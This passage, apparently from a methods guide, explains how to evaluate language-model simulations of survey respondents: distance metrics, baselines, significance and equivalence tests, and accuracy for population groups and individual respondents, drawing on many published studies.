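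Resampling respondents shows how results might vary if other people answered the same questions. A claim about how well a model simulates surveys in general also requires resampling the questions, keeping all the data from each question together. *Wrong Together* (2026), for example, compares 2,616 answer shares from 720 question-and-country distributions and groups them by question when computing uncertainty. Shares from the same question depend on one another, so treating all 2,616 as independent would make the confidence intervals too narrow. When comparing two models, the evaluator should use the same resampled questions for both, because a question that is hard for one is often hard for the other.

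### Choosing a baseline

A baseline is a prediction that needs no language model. The simplest gives every option an equal share. Its Wasserstein distance from H is 0.25, its total variation distance is 0.15 and its sum of squared gaps is 0.0225. It beats all three simulations on total variation and squared gaps, and only A beats it on Wasserstein distance. It does unusually well here because H is fairly even, but it would do badly on a question where 90% of people choose the same option.

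When a simulation targets a group or an individual, a harder baseline is the distribution of responses across the whole survey. Comparing the two shows whether the persona adds anything, and simulations often fail to beat the baseline. The comparison can also reveal faults that averages hide. In *Beyond Averages* (2026), models looked good at predicting average quantities, but their full distributions were further from the human ones than a baseline built from the overall human distribution was.

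If a survey repeats each year, last year's result is an obvious baseline for a simulation. Suppose 38% of people agreed last year and 40% agree now. A simulation that gives 45% may easily beat a baseline that assigns every answer an equal share, but last year's figure would have been more useful because it is off by only 2 points rather than 5.

The strictest comparison is with a regression that uses the same personal data as the personas, such as an ordered logit for answers on a scale. The baselines in *When Synthetic Users Fail* are overall shares, shares looked up by demographic group, logistic regression and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Such baselines learn from other people's answers to the question being predicted, and the language model may never have seen those answers. The comparison is fair for someone who already has some answers and wants to fill in the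 rest. For a new question, the baseline should use only data available before the survey.

### Option order and near-uniform answers

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner) shows why the equal-share guess matters. The researchers put 25 questions from the 2019 American Community Survey to 43 models and compared the models' token probabilities with answers from about 3.2 million people. All the models favoured whichever answer was labelled "A", and the smallest models often chose it almost regardless of the question.

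The order of the answer options strongly affects the model's answer to a question about whether someone has given birth in the past year. The model assigns "yes" a probability of 88% when "yes" is option A, but only 16% when "no" is option A. Averaging the two orders gives 52%, close to a coin flip, although most people answer "no".

After averaging over the possible orders in this way, the researchers found that base models gave each answer a nearly equal share on every question. Models trained to follow instructions varied more between questions, but their answers were still closer to equal shares than to the census. GPT-4 came closest to the human answers, but even its answers were closer to equal shares on 19 of the 25 questions.

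Because the models give each answer a nearly equal share, they also seem closest to the groups whose answers are most evenly spread. Besides the Pew surveys mentioned earlier, the researchers found this pattern across US states and among countries in two international surveys. An evaluator can check for it by measuring how far an equal-share guess is from each group's answers. If those distances put the groups in the same order as the model's distances do, the model's ranking is no evidence that it represents some groups better.

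The results apply to token probabilities from models released by 2024, not to stated distributions, which beat equal shares in Meister and colleagues' tests.

### SimBench

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, built the equal-share guess into the score itself:

$$S=100\left(1-\frac{TV(P,Q)}{TV(P,U)}\right),$$

where $P$ is the human distribution, $Q$ the simulated one and $U$ the equal-share guess. A perfect match scores 100 and the guess scores 0. When human answers are nearly even, the denominator is close to zero, so the benchmark replaces it with the average over all questions in the same data set.

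SimBench combines 20 data sets, including opinion polls, moral dilemmas and economic choices. Of the 45 models that Hu and colleagues tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.80. Most scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. The best model did much better on opinion questions, scoring 67.2 on OpinionQA, but when predicting how funny people find jokes, even the leading models were often less accurate than a guess that gives every answer an equal share.

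These scores are compatible with the census findings. Suppose 90% of people answer yes and a model predicts 65%. The prediction is 15 points from an even split and 25 points from the true share, so it is closer to an even split than to the real responses. But guessing an even split would give an error of 40 points. The model's error is 37.5% smaller, so it still scores 37.5.

Hu and colleagues also found that training models to follow instructions helped on questions where people mostly agreed and hurt where their answers were most diverse. They suggest that this training makes models favour a single answer. But they used token probabilities for the base models and stated distributions for the instruction-tuned ones, so part of the difference may come from the method of measurement. Base models would also score well on the most diverse questions if they spread probability almost evenly across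 the options.

The score ignores the order of the options on a Likert scale, so A, B and C would all score −33 if H's own distance were the denominator. An evaluator can fix this by using Wasserstein distances in the same formula, which gives 20 for A, −140 for B and −60 for C. Even a perfect simulation would score below 100 because of sampling noise in the human data.

A newer model can score lower. Łajewska and colleagues computed the SimBench score for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is newer than the leader in the original test. The score was negative in eight of nine set-ups and 10.4 in the ninth. They collected one answer from each of 1,000 personas, with sampling randomness turned off, whereas the original leader stated the percentage for each answer directly. The questions also differed, so the lower scores don't show that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would do worse than the original leader on the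 same test.

Specialised training may help more. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) presents Chiron, a model trained on behavioural data. On 15 social science studies kept out of its training, its average distribution error was 0.0755, compared with 0.1248 to 0.1638 for general-purpose models. The test used different data and a different error measure from SimBench, so the results can't be converted into SimBench scores.

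### Testing whether two distributions are equal

Hong and colleagues object that no particular distance obviously counts as large. They instead test the hypothesis that the human and simulated answers come from the same distribution. Their permutation test works as follows:

1. Compute a statistic that measures how far the two sets of answers differ. They compare each option's count in each set with the count expected if both sets had the same shares, square the difference and divide it by the expected count.
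2. Pool all the answers and randomly divide them into two sets of the original sizes.
3. Recompute the statistic, and repeat the shuffle many times.
4. Take the share of shuffles whose statistic is larger than the original one. This is the p-value.

If the p-value is below 5%, the evaluator rejects the hypothesis that the distributions are equal. Hong and colleagues' statistic ignores the order of the options, but the sum of squared gaps works just as well in the same procedure. They also used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which needs no shuffling. In large samples, the test rejects at the 5% level when the statistic exceeds

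$$1.36\sqrt{\frac1n+\frac1m}.$$

This threshold is 0.086 when both samples have 500 answers and 0.22 when one has 40 and the other 500. Simulation A's true value is 0.20, so the test would almost certainly reject it in the first case but often accept it in the second. A result that isn't significant can therefore mean that the simulation is good or that the survey is small. The threshold is also too high for a five-point scale, because the formula assumes continuous answers.

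Hong and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-Turbo on 498 OpinionQA questions, prompting it to answer as one demographic group at a time. For every group, its answers failed their permutation test on at least 75% of the questions. A perfect simulation would fail about 25 questions by chance, so noise alone can't explain this many failures. But the questions were chosen because people disagree about them, and the failure rate was lower on those where people agreed more.

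### How many respondents a simulation is worth

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, turn the error into a sample size. In their opening example, 40% of real people say yes and 60% of simulated ones do. A confidence interval based on six simulated answers includes the truth but is too wide to be useful. By about 18 answers it has narrowed around 60% and excludes the truth. Their method looks for the largest number of simulated answers that is still safe:

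1. Take a set of questions with known human answers, and simulate many answers to each.
2. For every sample size $k$, compute a confidence interval from the first $k$ simulated answers to each question. Multiply the sampling variance by a factor $C$ to allow for the model's bias.
3. Count the share of questions whose human average falls outside its interval.
4. Choose the largest $k$ for which this share stays at or below $\alpha/2$, at that size and every smaller one, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable failure rate.
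5. Divide $k$ by $C$ to get the number of human respondents the simulation is worth.

The limit is $\alpha/2$ because the human averages have sampling error too. When an interval misses the true average, the observed average falls on the same side of the truth as the interval about half the time, and the miss can then go undetected.

With $\alpha$ at 5% and $C$ at 2, GPT-4o was worth about 58 people on 385 five-option questions from OpinionQA. On school mathematics questions, where the models predicted how many pupils would answer correctly, all eight were worth about 20 people or fewer. On questions left out of the calibration, the intervals missed about as often as intended, or less often.

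Huang and colleagues' figure of 58 is more useful for comparing models under the same formula than for deciding how many real interviews to drop. A real sample of 58 people with a standard deviation of 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, has an ordinary margin of error of about 0.13. The experiments used a more cautious formula that remains valid in small samples. With the corresponding 116 simulated answers, that formula gives a margin of about 0.55 in each direction, so the interval covers over half the scale. The figure of 58 also isn't comparable with the 23 and 49 respondents that Bang and colleagues reported, which came from average squared errors.

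The guarantee applies to an average over questions similar to those used for calibration. It doesn't identify the questions on which the model fails.

### Fidelity curves

Lin, Wang and Iyengar (2025), in *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves*, report the whole range of errors across questions. Their curve shows, for example, an error that 80% of questions stay below. Simply sorting the observed errors would mix the model's mistakes with the survey's sampling noise, so they first compute a cautious error for each question:

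$$\hat\Delta_j=\max_{u\in C_j}L(u,\hat q_j),$$

where $C_j$ is a range of plausible human values for question $j$, $\hat q_j$ is the simulated value and $L$ is any distance. This is the largest error consistent with the survey. They then sort these errors from smallest to largest.

The plausible range sometimes misses the true human value, so the curve is read at a slightly higher point than the one requested. If the ranges have an average confidence level of 87%, the bound for 80% of questions is the value below which 82.6% of the cautious errors fall ($0.87\times0.80+0.13=0.826$).

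The evaluation covered 235 questions from the World Values Survey, with up to 500 people and 200 simulated answers per question. GPT-4o had the steadiest curve, followed closely by GPT-5 mini. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 235B made much larger errors on their worst questions. All four models beat a baseline that gives every answer option an equal share on more than 80% of questions. A baseline that reused human answers from similarly worded questions also did well over most of the curve, so a model that only matches it adds little for someone with access to old surveys.

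For a buyer who will ask only a few questions, the worst part of the curve may matter more than the average, but it is also the hardest part to estimate. With 235 questions, the formal guarantee allows coverage to fall short by about 10.5 percentage points, so a bound meant to cover 90% of questions is only guaranteed to cover about 79.5%. Lin and colleagues also measured error as the squared difference between average answers, which would give Simulation C an error of zero despite its narrow spread. Using the Wasserstein distance for $L$ would correct this.

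### Ranking the options with RADIUS

RADIUS, the set of measures that Łajewska and colleagues propose, adds the order of the options by popularity. Its four parts are:

- top rank match, which is 1 if the simulation's most popular option is also the human favourite or statistically tied with it;
- rank correlation, which compares the popularity order of all the options;
- total variation distance;
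- distribution homogeneity, which is 1 if a chi-square test finds no significant difference between the distributions.

To find ties, they resample the human answers 1,000 times and compute an interval for each option's share. They treat an option as tied with the most common one if the two intervals overlap. In H, 30% of people choose "neither" and 25% choose "agree". With 500 respondents these intervals overlap, so simulation A passes even though its most common answer is "agree", but it fails with 5,000 respondents because the intervals no longer overlap.

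A simulation can score better than a simple baseline on ranking measures but worse on distribution measures. On the General Social Survey, a bell-shaped guess that ignored the question's content had a total variation distance of 0.25, better than the 0.31 to 0.38 of the persona simulations. But it identified the most common answer on only 45% of questions, compared with 67% to 77% for the simulations.

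Fine-tuning can bring a model's response distribution closer to the real one without correcting its most likely answer. Łajewska and colleagues reproduced a model that other researchers had fine-tuned on survey data and found that the training reduced the total variation distance from real responses on 82.5% of World Values Survey questions. On 45.9% of those improved questions, the model's most likely answer still differed from the respondents' most common answer.

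Which option is most popular matters less on a Likert scale than in a choice between products, because "agree" and "strongly agree" may swap places without much change in opinion. The popularity order also does not measure spread. C ranks all five options in the same order as H, so it scores perfectly on both ranking measures even though it has none of H's strong disagreement.

### If every simulation fails

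The homogeneity test rejected nearly every simulation that Łajewska and colleagues tried, including one with a total variation distance of only 0.08, measured between about 4,900 people and 1,000 simulated respondents. With enough data, a test of equality will reject any simulation that isn't exact. For example, with 10,000 answers on each side, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov threshold is 0.019. A simulation that shifts 2% of answers by one step will then fail about half the time, and almost always with larger samples.

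This is a sound objection to using significance as the pass mark. The remedy is to decide beforehand how large an error the intended use can tolerate, then require evidence that the error is smaller. In an equivalence test, the evaluator computes a 90% confidence interval for the error and accepts the simulation only if the whole interval lies within the tolerance. This is equivalent to running two tests at the 5% level, one for errors that are too high and one for errors that are too low. Under this test, a small survey makes passing harder because it widens the interval.

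*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) shows how the choice of tolerance can change the number of models that pass. It tested eight models on how homeowners and renters differ in their reaction to affordable housing being built nearby, with a tolerance of 0.20 points on the support scale. Qwen 2.5 14B passed because the interval for its error, −0.058 to 0.139, fell within the tolerance. Phi-4 14B failed, with an interval from 0.041 to 0.232. It would have passed at 0.25, even though its error was significantly different from zero. No model would have passed at 0.10. Someone who chose the tolerance after seeing these intervals could therefore have reported zero, one or two successes.

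Sampling error in the human data limits how strict the tolerance can be. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) calculates the smallest tolerance that any independent simulation could meet as 1.645 times the standard error of the human result. In the experiment it examines, an AI facilitator led groups to discuss 2.9 more facts on average, with a standard error of 0.81, so the smallest usable tolerance was 1.33 facts, almost half the effect. For the average answer in H, the same calculation gives 0.09 scale steps with 500 people and 0.31 with 40.

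A tolerance can also be too generous. *Wrong Together* sets its margins before the human answers are seen and allows a total variation distance of 0.15 for a full distribution. Equal shares are exactly 0.15 from H, so an uninformed guess would just meet the standard on that question. A tolerance for H should be clearly below 0.15, but with only 40 respondents even a perfect simulation is 0.13 away on average. A survey that small can't show whether a simulation is good enough, so the evaluator should report the result as undecided.

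## Fit within population groups

A simulation can match a population's overall distribution of answers exactly and still be wrong about every group in it. Suppose equal numbers of urban and rural residents answer a question on a five-point agreement scale, and their combined answers form H, the human distribution from the earlier examples.

| Share giving each answer (%) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
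|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban, real | 5 | 10 | 30 | 35 | 20 | 3.55 |
| Urban, simulated | 0 | 0 | 20 | 50 | 30 | 4.10 |
| Rural, real | 15 | 30 | 30 | 15 | 10 | 2.75 |
| Rural, simulated | 20 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 2.20 |
| Both groups, real or simulated | 10 | 20 | 30 | 25 | 15 | 3.15 |

The pooled Wasserstein distance is zero, but the distance within each group is 0.55 steps. The simulated urban residents agree too much and the simulated rural residents too little, so the errors cancel when the groups are pooled. A simulation that gave both groups the pooled distribution would be off by only 0.40 steps in each.

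If the simulation has the right mix of groups, its pooled distance from the real distribution can't exceed the average of the group distances, weighted by population share. Small group errors therefore guarantee a small national error, but the national error can also be small when group errors are large.

### Exaggeration and flattening

Urban residents' average answer is really 0.80 steps higher than rural residents', but the simulation makes the difference 1.90. The ratio

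$$r=\frac{\text{simulated difference}}{\text{real difference}}$$

is about 2.4. A ratio above 1 means that the simulation exaggerates the difference between the groups. A ratio between 0 and 1 means that it flattens the difference, and a negative ratio means that it reverses it. Giving both groups the pooled distribution flattens the difference completely, so $r=0$.

In this example, each group's error is $|r-1|\times 0.40$ steps. A simulation that matches the pooled distribution but more than doubles the real difference between groups therefore fits each group worse than one that gives every group the same distribution.

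Simulations that exaggerate the differences between groups often also show too little variation within each group. The difference between the two group means accounts for 11% of the variance in the real answers and 63% in the simulated ones. The standard deviation of both groups' answers combined doesn't reveal this, because it is 1.19 in both the real and simulated data.

The sum of squared gaps separates the two kinds of error exactly. Let $\delta_{gk}$ be the gap between the simulated and real cumulative shares for group $g$ at point $k$, let $\pi_g$ be the group's share of the population, and let $\delta_k$ be the pooled gap. Then

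$$\sum_g\pi_g\,\delta_{gk}^2=\delta_k^2+\sum_g\pi_g\,(\delta_{gk}-\delta_k)^2.$$

The average group error equals the pooled error plus the error in the differences between groups. In the example, the average group error summed over the scale is 0.0975, all of it from error in the differences between groups.

### Why one simulation can do both

A model that always gives a group's most common answer can exaggerate some differences between groups and erase others. Suppose 55% of urban residents and 45% of rural residents agree with a statement, and the rest disagree. The simulated shares would be 100% and 0%, turning a 10-point difference into a 100-point one. If the real shares were 80% and 60%, both simulated shares would be 100%, and the 20-point difference would disappear.

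Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, describe a test of digital twins that Pew Research Center ran in 2026. Pew told a language model the demographics of each member of its panel and how that member had answered past surveys, then had the model fill in new surveys in the member's place. *AI survey samples poorly replicate human public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a chapter of Pew's report, says that the synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal. Models that mostly return a group's most common answer would produce both faults. The report's main page, *Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys* (Smith, 2026), reports especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults.

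*Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* describes a 2026 reproduction of three questionnaires from Pew's panel in which the overall error in the simulated shares averaged about 12 percentage points across nearly 300 questions.

### Differences that shrink or reverse

In their own experiments, Wang and colleagues mostly found flattening. They simulated 1,000 members of Pew's panel on 63 questions about economic inequality, and 1,513 US respondents to the International Social Survey Programme on 27 questions about national identity and citizenship. They gave eleven open-weight models eight of each person's earlier answers, with or without 15 demographic facts. They then averaged the models' probabilities for each answer option over the members of a group, instead of using a single answer per person.

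They then listed every pair of groups whose real answers clearly differed. The shares on one side of the scale had to be at least 5 points apart, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. More than 1,200 differences qualified in each survey. A model reproduced a difference if its simulated answers passed the same test in the same direction.

With the demographic facts, the median model reproduced 41.8% of the differences in the Pew panel, up from 22.6% without them. The median ratio of simulated to real difference was 0.21 in both surveys. A logistic regression given the same information and trained on other people's answers to the same question reached 0.74 and 0.55. Selecting only clear differences favours those that chance has enlarged, but this lowers the ratios for both the models and the regression, so it can't explain the gap between them.

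The models did much better on people's circumstances, such as debts and savings, than on their attitudes. In the Pew panel, the median model reproduced 76% of the differences in circumstances and 22% of those in attitudes, compared with 92% and 77% for the regression. The models did worst on religion in that panel, with a median ratio of 0.63 for circumstances and zero for attitudes. Roman Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government isn't responsible for providing an adequate retirement income, but seven of the eleven models predicted that atheists would be more likely to say so. In the other survey, the median ratio for ethnic origin was 0.01, and almost half of the ethnic differences the models produced were in the wrong direction.

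Wang and colleagues also paired each person's earlier answers with a randomly chosen person's demographic profile, to see which one determined the simulated group differences. People with incomes of $100,000 or more were 45 points more likely than those earning $30,000 to $50,000 to hold stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside retirement accounts. The median model gave a difference of 51 points when the researchers grouped the simulated answers by the income stated in the prompt, but only 2 points when they grouped them by people's actual income. A model can therefore reproduce a known group difference, which is a common way to validate a silicon sample, while making almost no use of the earlier answers of the people it simulates.

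*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports even more extreme flattening. When the whole demographic identity in an ordinary prompt was replaced, the change in the model's answers was less than 2% of their error. Racial attributes had the weakest effect.

Flattening the differences between groups causes the largest errors for small groups. Suppose 12% of a population belongs to one group, the other 88% to another, and the two differ by 20 points on a question. A simulation that gives both groups the correct overall share is off by 17.6 points for the smaller group and 2.4 points for the larger. A model that ignores race will therefore look fairly accurate for White Americans and inaccurate for Black Americans.

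### Which groups come off worst

Several studies find the largest errors among Republicans and conservatives. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, used 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 US adults. They divided the respondents into 20 groups by ideology (five levels), gender (man or woman) and race (White or non-white), and asked GPT-4o mini to state each group's distribution of answers to each question.

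The average Wasserstein distance, as a share of the scale's length, was 0.090 over the 1,680 combinations. In a regression that controlled for question content, the distance was about 0.016 higher for conservative and very conservative groups than for moderates. Gender and race made almost no difference. The finding on race is weak evidence, however, because "non-white" combines groups whose errors may cancel, as they do in the urban and rural example.

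Gong and colleagues also asked the model to answer as a member of each group, 20 times per question. These repeated answers fit worse than the stated distribution in 77% of cases, and the model often gave the same answer all 20 times. The comparison somewhat favors the stated distributions, since even 20 perfect draws from H would have an average distance of about 0.07. The errors of the stated distributions were also easier to predict. A regression using only the group, the prompt and the question's wording explained 53% of the variation in distance on questions not used to fit it. A pollster could use such a regression to decide which groups and topics still need real interviews.

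In the draft paper *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) simulated how more than 17,000 respondents to the 2021 edition of the same survey answered 30 policy questions. The table gives GPT-3.5 Turbo's average error in the share supporting each policy.

| Group | Respondents | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17,673 | 10.3 |
| Democrats | 7,701 | 17.6 |
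| Independents | 5,168 | 16.7 |
| Republicans | 4,804 | 29.5 |
| White Republicans | 4,156 | 29.0 |
| Black Republicans | 121 | 26.9 |

The error for all respondents combined is smaller than the error for any party, so the parties' errors must partly cancel. Republicans had the largest median error for every model in the paper's party comparison except GPT-5 mini, which did worst on independents. All three models that Huang and Lee tested also predicted Republicans less accurately than Democrats on their vaccine safety question.

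These figures only partly support Shor and colleagues' conclusion that models can't simulate rare groups. The average error was slightly smaller for Black Republicans than for White Republicans. The simulation did much worse for Black Republicans on another measure, apparently the share of policies on which the simulated majority took the same side as the real one, which was 50% for Black Republicans and 83% for White Republicans. That measure is sensitive to small errors when a group is closely divided. With 121 people, sampling error alone is typically 4.5 points on an evenly split question.

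Verasight's first test, in June 2025, simulated 1,500 US adults from their demographic and political details. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes the test's results on approval of Donald Trump and voting intention. The models missed the national shares by between 4 and 23 points. The average error for the main demographic groups was about 8 points, rising to 15 for Black respondents on disapproval of Trump. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* later gave the same test's average error across groups as 10 points, with errors of up to 30 points for the smallest groups. A group that is 2% of the sample has 30 people and a margin of error of about 18 points, so part of a 30-point miss could be noise.

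Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* found that a newer model, given more information about each person, still failed to match real responses within population groups. Verasight has a commercial interest in this result too, but independent studies have found group errors of similar size.

Comparing answers with and without a persona can also show whether the persona helps at all. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for about 2,350 US respondents to the World Values Survey, using 31 questions, eight personal attributes and two small open models. Llama 2 13B matched 36.6% of people's answers with a persona and 37.0% without one. Qwen3 4B matched 39.8% with a persona and 39.1% without one. Choosing at random would match 27.3%.

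The persona changed which groups the models matched best. For Llama, accuracy rose from 34.7% to 36.6% among people on low incomes and fell from 37.9% to 36.7% among those on medium incomes. Taday Morocho and colleagues warn that such shifts can make simulations less faithful to groups, although here the persona made accuracy more equal between these two groups. Many of the largest shifts were in tiny groups. Qwen's score for farm owners rose by 6 points, but there were only four of them, so the change amounts to about seven answers out of 124. The study also counted matches person by person, so a group could score well even if its simulated answers varied far too little.

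### Groups defined by two or more traits

A simulation can score well for women and for Republicans but poorly for Republican women. Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested eight models on every combination of traits shared by at least 20 respondents in 15 waves of Pew's panel. Among real people, a group's opinions were roughly the sum of the effects of its separate traits, while simulated respondents mostly reflected one trait. In 75% to 82% of groups defined by two traits, one trait alone explained the model's answers better than the sum of both effects did, and adding a third trait changed almost nothing.

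Suppose 50% of all respondents support a policy, with support 15 points higher among Black respondents and 20 points lower among Republicans. Adding these differences gives a prediction of 45% support among Black Republicans. A model that responds only to party would give 30%. It would still look accurate in a comparison of parties, and also for Black respondents as a whole if most of them belonged to a party it simulated well.

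The models kept a mostly arbitrary trait, but they systematically dropped race and religion, the strongest influences on real opinion. Shor and colleagues similarly found that models relied heavily on party. *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that inaccurate estimates for groups can mislead public outreach, consultation and policy design.

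Few surveys have enough respondents to check a simulation against many combinations of traits. Pollsters often estimate responses in small groups by multilevel regression and poststratification, which uses data from similar, larger groups and then weights the estimates by census counts. An evaluator can use these estimates as the human reference, but they depend on the regression's assumptions. For example, if the regression assumes that the effects of traits add up, its estimates aren't a fair test of a simulation in which the effect of one trait depends on another.

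### How to score groups

An evaluation of groups can proceed as follows:

1. Choose the groups and a minimum size before seeing any scores. Assign people to groups from the survey's own records, and apply the survey weights within each group.
2. Score every group with the same distance, and give the score of the whole survey's distribution beside it.
3. Compare the real and simulated differences between groups, recording both the size and the direction.
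4. Correct the scores for sampling noise.
5. Name the group with the worst score and give its confidence interval.
6. Repeat these steps for every combination of traits that has enough respondents.

The second step applies the whole-survey baseline from the previous section. Bang and colleagues measured how accurately this baseline predicts a group's responses. For Democrats, Republicans and independents in recent polls, it was as accurate as a sample of 11 respondents from the group, which means an error of about 15 points on an evenly split question. For 20 groups in the General Social Survey, it was as accurate as a sample of 36, or an error of about 8 points. When the overall result is already known, an analyst can have the model estimate responses for the group and the whole public in one call, then use the known result to adjust the group estimate. For the GPT and Claude models, this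 worked much less well when the two estimates came from separate calls.

The difference between two groups is noisier than either group's share because it includes sampling error from both. In the first example, 55% of urban and 25% of rural residents agree or strongly agree. With 40 people in each group, the 30-point difference has a margin of error of about 20 points. The simulated difference is 80 points, so the ratio $r$ could be from 1.6 to 8. When the real difference might be close to zero, the evaluator should report the error in points instead of the ratio. To avoid the selection bias described above, the evaluator can choose the pairs of groups with one half of the respondents and measure the differences with the other half.

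For the sum of squared gaps, the noise correction from the section on scores works for each group, using that group's number of respondents. It removes the bias on average, but the worst group's score will still tend to be too high, because a group can rank worst partly by chance. A perfect simulation of H compared with 40 people scores above 0.05 about one time in twenty, as noted in the previous section. With 20 such groups, the chance that at least one exceeds 0.05 is 64%.

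To estimate how bad the worst group's score would look by chance, an evaluator can assume the simulation is correct and draw an artificial survey from its group distributions, with the same number of people in each group as the real survey. The evaluator then scores each group, records the worst score, and repeats the process with a new artificial survey each time, for a thousand surveys in total.

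Researchers can check whether a model's percentages for different groups are consistent without using human data. If the groups together make up the public, the model's figure for the whole public must lie between the lowest and highest group figures. For example, figures of 60% for Democrats, 50% for independents and 40% for Republicans are inconsistent with a figure of 65% for everyone.

### Combining the group scores

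An evaluator comparing several models usually wants one number for each, and can get it by weighting groups by size, counting them equally, or taking only the group with the largest error. Shor and colleagues weighted each party by its number of respondents. The table also shows the results of the other two rules for three of their models, using the median error over the 30 policies in percentage points.

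| Model | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Weighted by size | Equal weights | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 8.4 | 14.7 | 24.2 | 14.5 | 15.8 | 24.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9.4 | 11.1 | 31.3 | 15.9 | 17.3 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 10.9 | 20.7 | 19.0 | 16.0 | 16.9 | 20.7 |

GPT-5 mini comes last when size counts, second with equal weights and first on its worst group.

Weighting each group's error by its population share gives the typical error for a randomly chosen person's group. This suits a user who will apply the group estimates to the whole population, such as a campaign deciding which message to send to each voter. It is also the only weighting under which the error always splits into pooled error and error in group differences. But it can hide a serious failure in a small group.

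Weighting groups equally suits a report that lists a score for each group, because readers may rely on any of those scores. But the average then depends on how the evaluator defines the groups. Splitting "other religions" into five faiths, for example, gives those respondents five times as much influence. Noisy scores from small groups also count as much as precise ones, which makes the average less stable.

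A simple average over all pairs of groups gives more weight to attributes with more groups. Two genders form one pair, while ten religious groups form 45, so the average would mostly reflect comparisons between religious groups. Wang and colleagues report each attribute separately for this reason. If an evaluator must combine them, it is better to average within each attribute first and then across attributes.

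For most uses, the population-weighted average and the worst group's result together are more informative than either alone. If people will make decisions about each group separately, the evaluator should require every group to pass the equivalence test from the previous section. If a group's result is undecided, nobody should use the simulation for that group before interviewing more of its members.

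## Fit for individual respondents

A simulation can match every group's distribution and still assign answers to the wrong people. Shuffling the simulated answers among the members of each group would leave that group's distribution unchanged but remove all information about how its members differ.

An evaluator needs to check individual answers when somebody will treat a simulated answer as a particular person's. For example, a researcher may want to fill in a question that some panel members skipped and then relate their answers to their health records, or a company may want to choose which customers get an offer. Someone who only wants percentages can skip this check. The check requires a real answer from each person being simulated, and the persona must not contain that answer or a near copy of it.

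### Measures of individual agreement

Let $y_i$ be person $i$'s real answer to a question and $x_i$ the simulated one. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average of $|x_i-y_i|$, in scale steps. The correlation across people shows whether those with higher real answers also have higher simulated ones. The variance ratio is $\operatorname{Var}(x)/\operatorname{Var}(y)$, so a value below 1 means that the simulated answers vary too little. Weighted kappa, in its most common version, is

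$$\kappa=1-\frac{\text{MSE}}{D},\qquad D=\operatorname{Var}(x)+\operatorname{Var}(y)+(\bar x-\bar y)^2,$$

where MSE is the average squared difference between the paired answers. $D$ is the MSE to expect after randomly shuffling the simulated answers among the people. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than a shuffle gives 0.

In an invented example, four people answer 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a five-point scale.

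| Simulated answers | MAE | Correlation | Weighted kappa | Variance ratio | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3 (everyone the same) | 1.0 | undefined | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 (one step too high) | 1.0 | 1 | 0.71 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2, 2, 3, 3 (too narrow) | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2, 4, 1, 3 (wrong people) | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A simulation that ranks everyone correctly can have the same MAE as one that gives everybody the same answer. Like the Wasserstein distance to single answers, the MAE favours predictions at the median. It is never smaller than the Wasserstein distance between the real and simulated distributions, because that distance uses the closest possible pairing of real and simulated answers, while the MAE uses the actual pairs.

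Correlation does not detect errors that shift or stretch all the answers together. It also has to be calculated across people, separately for each question, because a simulation can correlate highly with one person's answers to many questions just by reflecting which statements are generally popular.

The variance ratio doesn't depend on who gave which answer. A low ratio also isn't always a fault. If a model predicts each person's expected answer as well as the persona allows, its predictions should vary less than real answers do, because people with the same persona differ. Those predictions would still make a poor silicon sample, because they vary too little.

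Weighted kappa combines error, spread and average in one number, so a change in it is hard to interpret. In the table, the simulation that is one step too high has a higher kappa than the narrow one, although its errors are twice as large. Kappa can also rise while errors grow. Suppose real answers have a variance of 1, and a model's predictions have the right mean and correlate with them at 0.4. The MSE is smallest, at 0.84, when the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.4, and kappa is then 0.28. Stretching the same predictions until they vary as much as the real answers raises the MSE to 1.20 but also raises kappa to 0.40.

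### Predicting 340 people's views on vaccines

Huang and Lee tested two questions on the 340 General Social Survey respondents described earlier. One was the five-point question on whether vaccines are safe. The other was about how much confidence people had in the federal government to ensure the safety of COVID-19 vaccines, with three options from "a great deal" to "hardly any". The personas included sex, age, education, income, religion and party. Each model answered ten times per person, and they took its most common answer as the prediction.

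The benchmark was an ordered logit (a regression for ordered categories) that used the same six facts. Huang and Lee fitted it on nine tenths of the respondents and predicted the answers of the remaining tenth, repeating this with a different tenth each time until every respondent had a prediction. The table gives the results for vaccine safety.

| Predictor | Weighted kappa | Wasserstein (scale steps) | Variance ratio |
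|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered logit | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 1.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | about 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.26 |

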